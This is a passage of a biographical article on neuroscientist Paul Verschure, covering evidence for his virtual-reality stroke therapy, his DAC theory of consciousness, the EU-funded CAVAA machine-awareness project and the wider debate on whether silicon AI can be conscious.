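SPECS went on to publish several kinds of clinical study. In 2016 Ballester and colleagues addressed learned non-use, in which patients stop using a weak arm even though they still can. ICREA lists a 2019 randomised trial in which Grechuta and colleagues reported better recovery of language in people with nonfluent aphasia, who struggle to produce speech after brain damage. It also lists a 2020 randomised pilot trial by Maier and colleagues, which tested cognitive training in virtual reality for people with chronic stroke. The 2019 and 2020 trials concern speech and thinking, so they cannot confirm the original idea about arm movement.

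The broadest evidence on virtual reality in general comes from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research. *Virtual reality for stroke rehabilitation* (Laver, Lange and colleagues, 2025) covered 190 randomised trials with 7,188 participants. It reports effects as standardised mean differences, which are the difference between the groups' averages divided by the spread of individual results.

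| Outcome | Instead of other therapy | In addition to usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Arm function and activity | 0.20 (low certainty) | 0.42 (moderate) |
| Balance | 0.26 (low) | 0.68 (low) |
| Limits on everyday activity | 0.21 (moderate) | 0.22 (moderate) |

If results follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.20 places the average virtual-reality patient ahead of about 58% of the comparison group, where no effect would mean 50%. An effect of 0.42 corresponds to about 66%. But patients in the second column also had more total therapy, which may explain some of their gain. When virtual reality replaced other therapy, it had little or no effect on quality of life and social participation.

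Most of the trials were small; only 36 had more than 50 participants. Cochrane's *Virtual reality for stroke rehabilitation*, a summary for the public, adds that virtual reality may help most when people spend many hours on it, and that no trial reported serious unwanted effects.

The Cochrane averages combine ordinary video games with systems designed for patients. SPECS argues for purpose-built systems, and a 2019 meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues examined whether they have an advantage. The Cochrane figures can't show whether RGS does better than the average. They suggest that a modest benefit for the arm is realistic, and that claiming a large one would require strong trials of RGS itself.

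Verschure has a commercial interest in the answer because, according to ICREA, he is the founder and chief executive of Eodyne Systems, which sells technology for neurorehabilitation, education and cultural heritage. The 2010 paper declared no competing interests. In the NeurotechEU interview, Verschure calls the system effective and widely used. IBEC counted 20 centres using it in five countries at the time of the move, including the Barcelona hospitals Vall d'Hebron and La Esperanza. This count supports his claim that the system is widely used, but not that it is effective.

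### The European grant, a prize and wider projects

The largest single award of these years was an Advanced Grant for established researchers from the European Research Council. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists it at €2,469,268, with Pompeu Fabra as host. The project, cDAC, ran from 2014 to 2020 and studied what consciousness is for, since people become aware of a scene slightly after they begin to act on it and awareness can therefore look like a by-product. Verschure proposed that consciousness became useful when animals had to deal with others that have intentions. In his proposal, many fast control loops run in parallel, and a slower, single account of the scene helps the animal plan and work out which action led to which result. The project was to test this with a humanoid robot and stroke patients. According to CORDIS, a smaller follow-on grant went towards adding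 treatments for cognitive and emotional problems to RGS.

IBEC's project list gives Anna Mura, a senior member of SPECS, as principal investigator of cDAC, but CORDIS, the more authoritative source for European grants, lists Verschure.

Verschure won a €6,000 prize for knowledge transfer from Universitat Pompeu Fabra in June 2014, according to the university's *Premis a la transferència de coneixement, convocatòria 2014* (2014). Radboud University credits him with a 2015 Pompeu Fabra prize for the social impact of research. However, Pompeu Fabra's *Premi a la transferència de coneixement, convocatòria 2015* (2015) lists Joaquim Castellví and Antoni Ivorra as the winners of that year's knowledge-transfer prize. Radboud may have the year wrong, or may mean a separate award.

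Verschure also put much effort into connecting fields. The Convergent Science Network, whose second phase the EU funded from 2013 to 2016, linked neurotechnology with research on robots modelled on living things. He later chaired a foundation of the same name, whose website carries lectures from the Barcelona Cognition, Brain and Technology summer school. The school's podcast had reached 80 episodes by 2018. Verschure organised the annual Living Machines conference, on machines that imitate organisms or combine living and artificial parts, with the British roboticist Tony Prescott and others. Prescott, Nathan Lepora and Verschure edited a handbook on the subject, *Living Machines*, which Oxford University Press published in 2018.

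Verschure founded the Future Memory Foundation, which he chairs, after a visit to the memorial at Bergen-Belsen, the former Nazi concentration camp in northern Germany. He thought the presentation of its history needed improvement. The foundation works with memorial sites from Norway to Croatia. Visitors walk the grounds with a device that tracks their location and shows digital reconstructions of buildings that no longer stand. SPECS took part in Accessing Campscapes, a European project on former camps, from 2016 to 2019. Verschure and S. Wierenga described their approach in the journal *Holocaust Studies* in 2021.

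The reconstructions also draw on SPECS's view of learning. In the NeurotechEU interview, Verschure says that experiments with people who had electrodes implanted in their brains found that they remembered information better when they explored it actively than when it was presented to them. This is a reason to let visitors choose their own route through a camp, but a memory experiment cannot show whether they leave with a better understanding of its history.

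## Nijmegen, Elche and the work on machine awareness, since 2022

Verschure became professor of Neuroengineering at Radboud University in Nijmegen on 15 March 2022, three and a half months after his ICREA post in Barcelona ended. The chair belonged to the Faculty of Science, and Verschure worked at the Donders Institute, the university's centre for research on the brain and behaviour. In the university's announcement, he said his mission was to build a programme to develop technologies "from, with, and for the brain" and to scale them up with other researchers. He wanted engineers to learn from the efficiency and resilience of living systems.

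Verschure also coordinated NeurotechEU, an alliance of universities that hopes to create a new pan-European university for neurotechnology. In an interview for the alliance, he said he expected friction between the joint project and the habits of the individual universities, and regarded this as part of the experiment. He has since given up the role. An earlier version of the interview describes him as the coordinator and a later one, on NeurotechEU's website, as the previous coordinator, but neither dates the change.

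Between his Nijmegen appointment and January 2025, Verschure took up a post at Universidad Miguel Hernández in Elche, in south-eastern Spain. *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness*, by Evers, Farisco and colleagues, lists him as a co-author from the university's Alicante Institute of Neuroscience and Department of Health Psychology. In an interview published in June 2026, he gave his title as distinguished university professor.

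### A theory of what consciousness is for

Much of the research from these years rests on a theory of consciousness that Verschure published in 2016 as an extension of DAC. It starts from hidden states, which are facts that matter to an agent but that it cannot sense directly. Food behind a hill is one example, but other animals give rise to many more hidden states because they have intentions and can change them. Verschure places the origin of consciousness in the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago, when animals came to live among many others with their own goals. The timing is weak evidence by itself, since complex eyes and much else appeared in the same period.

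As in the cDAC proposal, many fast, unconscious processes control the body, and a slower, conscious one deals with a single scene at a time. The fast processes depend on guesses about hidden states. When things go well or badly, the outcome depends on all of them together and on what other animals did, so the slower process has to work out which of them should change. ISIR's *CAVAA*, a project description from a robotics institute at Sorbonne University in Paris, lists what an agent needs for this:

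1. It builds an internal model of its task that can run without input from the senses.
2. It combines what it perceives with what it only infers.
3. It simulates several possible futures for itself and the world in parallel.
4. It reduces these to a single scene, which is what it is aware of.
5. It uses this scene to adjust the values it attaches to things and to decide what to keep in memory.

In an invented example, a warehouse robot reaches a crossing at the same time as a worker. Its fast controller assigns a value of 2 to driving on, because this saves time, and −1 to waiting. The robot drives on and the worker has to jump back. The fast processes register a success because the robot hit nothing and arrived early. The slow process reconstructs the scene and includes what the sensors missed, that the worker meant to cross and was alarmed. The robot derives a norm of giving way to people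 at crossings and subtracts 4 from the value of driving on whenever somebody is near. Next time, the fast controller compares −2 with −1 and waits, without help from the slow process.

Nothing in the example requires the robot to feel anything. In philosophy, the hard problem of consciousness is the question of why any such process should come with experience. Verschure's response is a method he calls quale parsing, in which researchers build agents modelled closely on real brains and analyse what happens inside them. A quale is a single felt quality, such as the redness of red. Researchers have far better access to these agents' internal states than to an animal's, but they still need an independent reason to think that a given state is felt.

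The theory also predicts that agents can only begin to acquire norms if they start by assuming that others have intentions. Researchers could test this by building agents with and without that assumption, although a successful result would again show only what the agents can do.

ISIR exaggerates in saying that other theories offer no hypothesis about the function of consciousness. Global workspace theory, one of the best known, holds that consciousness makes information available throughout the brain. Verschure's more distinctive claim is that consciousness became necessary because of other agents.

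### Comparing animals and machines

If consciousness has a function, researchers can ask how far different animals and machines have the abilities that go with it. In *The Morphospace of Consciousness*, Xerxes Arsiwalla, Verschure and others proposed a way to compare them. In biology, a morphospace is a map of possible body forms. Theirs has axes for cognitive complexity, social complexity and autonomous complexity, which is how well a system keeps itself going. A chess program would be far along the cognitive axis and close to zero on the others. A bee would be much lower on the cognitive axis but higher on the other two, because it looks after itself and lives in an elaborate society.

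The map can be used to compare very different systems without first deciding which are conscious. However, a system's position on the map does not show whether it is conscious, because complexity and experience may not occur together. The social axis also reflects Verschure's own theory, and someone who believes a solitary animal could be fully conscious would have no reason to include it.

Evers and colleagues likewise give each system a profile rather than a score on a single scale. The profile has separate dimensions, such as richness of perception, unity over time and sense of self, so a machine could exceed humans on one and fall short on another. They concentrate on awareness, which they treat as one component of consciousness. To count as aware, a system must at least be able to select relevant information and use it intentionally to reach its goals.

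Evers and colleagues applied this definition to a robot controller that learns in two ways. One part predicts the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan, which is flexible but needs a lot of computing. Another repeats what has worked before, which needs less computing but is rigid. A third part switches between them. Evers and colleagues thought the controller might reasonably count as having an important dimension of awareness, because it selects information that serves its goals. They would not call it intentional, since its designers had defined the reward and there was no sign of an inner drive.

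DAC robots have drives, such as maintaining their energy. But programmers chose those drives and their initial target levels, so it is unclear why a DAC robot should count as intentional if the other controller does not. A defender of DAC would have to show that regulating a body justifies treating the two differently.

The paper sets a lower bar for consciousness in general. Evers and colleagues are willing to attribute "non-zero consciousness" to a system that scores above zero on any dimension, but they leave open whether some of the dimensions belong to consciousness or only to cognition. Until that is settled, a camera system with fairly rich perception could qualify, which few people would accept.

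### The CAVAA project

The attempt to build an aware machine began on 1 October 2022 with Counterfactual Assessment and Valuation for Awareness Architecture (CAVAA). It was one of eight projects chosen by the European Innovation Council, which funds new technology for the EU. In its call for proposals, the council had suggested that robots that appear aware could help gain people's trust. That aim is questionable by itself, because a machine can appear aware without being reliable.

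CAVAA's theory came from Verschure, who probably led the project. ISIR lists Radboud University first among the partners, but CORDIS gives the coordinator's address as Elche, so the coordination seems to have moved when Verschure did. Neither source names the project's leader. The other partners were the universities of Chemnitz, Oxford, Sheffield and Uppsala, Sorbonne University, the Greek research centre CERTH, and three companies: Verschure's own Eodyne, the Spanish robot maker Robotnik, and Tp21 of Germany.

 

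Radboud University lists a "2022 European Innovation Council Award" among Verschure's awards. This is probably the CAVAA grant, since the list also includes a research grant from 2014, but Radboud does not name the project.

The plan, according to Robotnik's *CAVAA*, was to add a virtualization layer to DAC. It would represent possible states of the world and the self independently of what the senses register at that moment. By March 2025 the partners had built these main parts, as CORDIS reports:

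| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Reactive layer | Balances the agent's needs, using a model of the hypothalamus |
| Adaptive layer | Builds maps of the surroundings that relate them to the agent itself |
| Contextual layer | Stores sequences of events, so that the agent learns from fewer attempts |
| Virtualization model | Simulates experiences, and reproduces many features of hippocampal replay |

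During replay, which neuroscientists observe in resting animals, cells in the hippocampus that were active along a route become active again in rapid sequence. A model that reproduces replay has some support from biology, but replay also occurs during sleep, so it is not a sign of awareness.

The contextual layer develops the idea behind the 2003 robot, which stored the routes that had led it to targets. Ismael Freire, Adrián Amil and Verschure published the new version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Their title states the main finding, that remembering sequences makes this kind of learning more efficient in its use of both experience and memory. Freire and Verschure came closer to the social problem at the centre of the theory in a 2023 workshop paper, also on CORDIS's list, which reported that agents can forage better together if they share accurate memories.

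Robotnik was to supply a simulated environment and a real robot, an adapted RB-KAIROS+, which has an arm on a mobile base. The robot was to explore unknown surroundings containing hidden states. By March 2025 the partners had written the software that carries sensor data into the architecture and movement commands out of it, and had trained the adaptive layer's map-building network in a warehouse environment. CORDIS gives no figures on robot performance and does not specify whether the warehouse was real.

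The partners also produced standard measures of awareness for animals and machines, designed to agree with people's judgements. This makes them useful for studying how people respond to robots but weaker as tests of awareness, because people may judge a machine by how aware it seems.

CAVAA ended on 30 September 2026, according to Uppsala University's *CAVAA*, or in October, according to Oxford. The progress report does not cover the last eighteen months, so it does not show whether the complete architecture worked in the planned tests of foraging, social interaction and computer games. The most informative test would compare the same robot with the virtualization layer on and off, as Verschure did with the contextual layer in 2003.

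A separate team under Julian Savulescu did the ethics work at Oxford, with Alberto Giubilini as project manager and Cristina Voinea as researcher. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Counterfactual Assessment and Valuation for Awareness Architecture*, they asked whether an AI system can invade someone's privacy, what it would take for AI to share human values, and how people want AI to treat what it learns about them. The subjects of their publications include language models personalised to one user and responsibility for medical AI. In spring 2025 they held a workshop on privacy, awareness and alignment that included participants from Google DeepMind. Verschure is not an author of any of the publications on the Oxford list.

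### Can silicon be conscious?

CAVAA assumed that artificial awareness is possible. In October 2026 the neuroscientist Anil Seth, the philosopher Ned Block and Giulio Tononi, Verschure's co-author on the 1995 robot paper, argued in *Nature* against a stronger possibility, artificial consciousness. In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, they concluded that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it is. They want researchers to treat AI as not conscious by default.

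They argue that intelligence, unlike consciousness, is about doing things, so progress in one need not bring progress in the other. They also challenge computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, and draw on theories in which the material a system is made of matters.

Their earlier work shows how much those theories differ. Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive, with a body that maintains itself and can die. Block has suggested that it may depend on the biological mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises both positions and notes that, by Seth's reasoning, conscious digital AI is very likely ruled out if computational functionalism is false, so he does not also have to prove that life is necessary.

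Tononi's integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) explains that some of the theory's supporters therefore judge whether a computer is conscious by its hardware, whatever program is running. On that view, adding a virtualization layer to a robot's software would not affect whether the robot is conscious.

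Steve Fleming, a neuroscientist who studies self-awareness, answered the argument about intelligence in *Unconscious by default?* (Fleming, 2026), on the blog *The Elusive Self*. He calls confident statements on either side dubious. He objects that Seth and colleagues define intelligence as performing functions, which covers every ability that cognitive science can measure. If so, no test of a machine's abilities could provide evidence of consciousness, and the argument depends largely on that definition.

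Fleming's objection helps DAC, because Verschure's theory identifies consciousness by what it does. If functions could never be evidence of consciousness, a robot that learned norms from hidden states would prove nothing about it, however well it learned them. But the objection doesn't address the other two arguments, and DAC has no direct answer to them. Evers and colleagues acknowledge that DAC's claim that artificial awareness is possible is a working hypothesis, which the research is supposed to test.

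Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. DAC fits the second part of this view, because a DAC robot has a body and needs that it must regulate, and a language model has neither. Still, those needs are numbers in a program, and the robot can be recharged if its battery runs out, whereas an animal that runs out of energy dies.

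*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* responds to the emphasis on biology by asking its supporters to identify what living material contributes, since pointing to the material does not explain why it is needed. This is a fair demand, but DAC faces a similar one. Evers and colleagues criticise researchers who measure integrated information and conclude, from the theory alone, that a system is conscious. Building Verschure's slow process into a robot and declaring the robot conscious on that basis would be the same mistake.

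### Clinicians, algorithms and AI risk

Verschure's most recent public remarks on AI concern medicine. In an interview at a Romanian conference (Dobran and Gherman 2026, *The 4th National Neurology Forum*), he predicts that neurorehabilitation will be "fundamentally digital". He expects patients to train with virtual-reality systems that run largely on their own. These systems would adjust the exercises when a patient is tired, analyse the data and write reports. His main reason is that there are too few therapists to supervise every session.

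In this division of labour, algorithms take over the mechanical parts of therapy and diagnosis, while clinicians continue to handle complicated combinations of symptoms, difficult decisions and the relationship with the patient. Verschure also claims that AI can already diagnose patients at home by telephone better than clinics can, because clinics lack time and staff. He cites no study in the interview, and he has an interest in the claim because he founded a company that sells such technology.

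Verschure is working with colleagues in Cluj and with other hospitals to bring RGS, the virtual-reality therapy for stroke, into Romanian healthcare. They plan to develop it with clinicians, patient organisations and those who pay for treatment, because he thinks nobody can present a finished system and tell others to use it. He hopes that Romania will set an example for Europe. He also wants the technology to connect the many specialists a stroke patient meets, from the ambulance crew to the family doctor. The interview contains no timetable or patient numbers.

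Verschure does not discuss AI risk, safety or regulation there or in the NeurotechEU interview. The nearest thing to a recent position is a passage in the nine-author paper by Evers and colleagues. They suggest that an aware AI might foresee the effects of its actions and so be easier to align with human values, but add that it might have no interest in human welfare. They want the effects of artificial awareness to be "closely followed and regulated where necessary". Verschure dismissed the idea of machines taking over the world as a fantasy at the time of Ada, more than twenty years earlier, so that remark does not show what he thinks of present systems.
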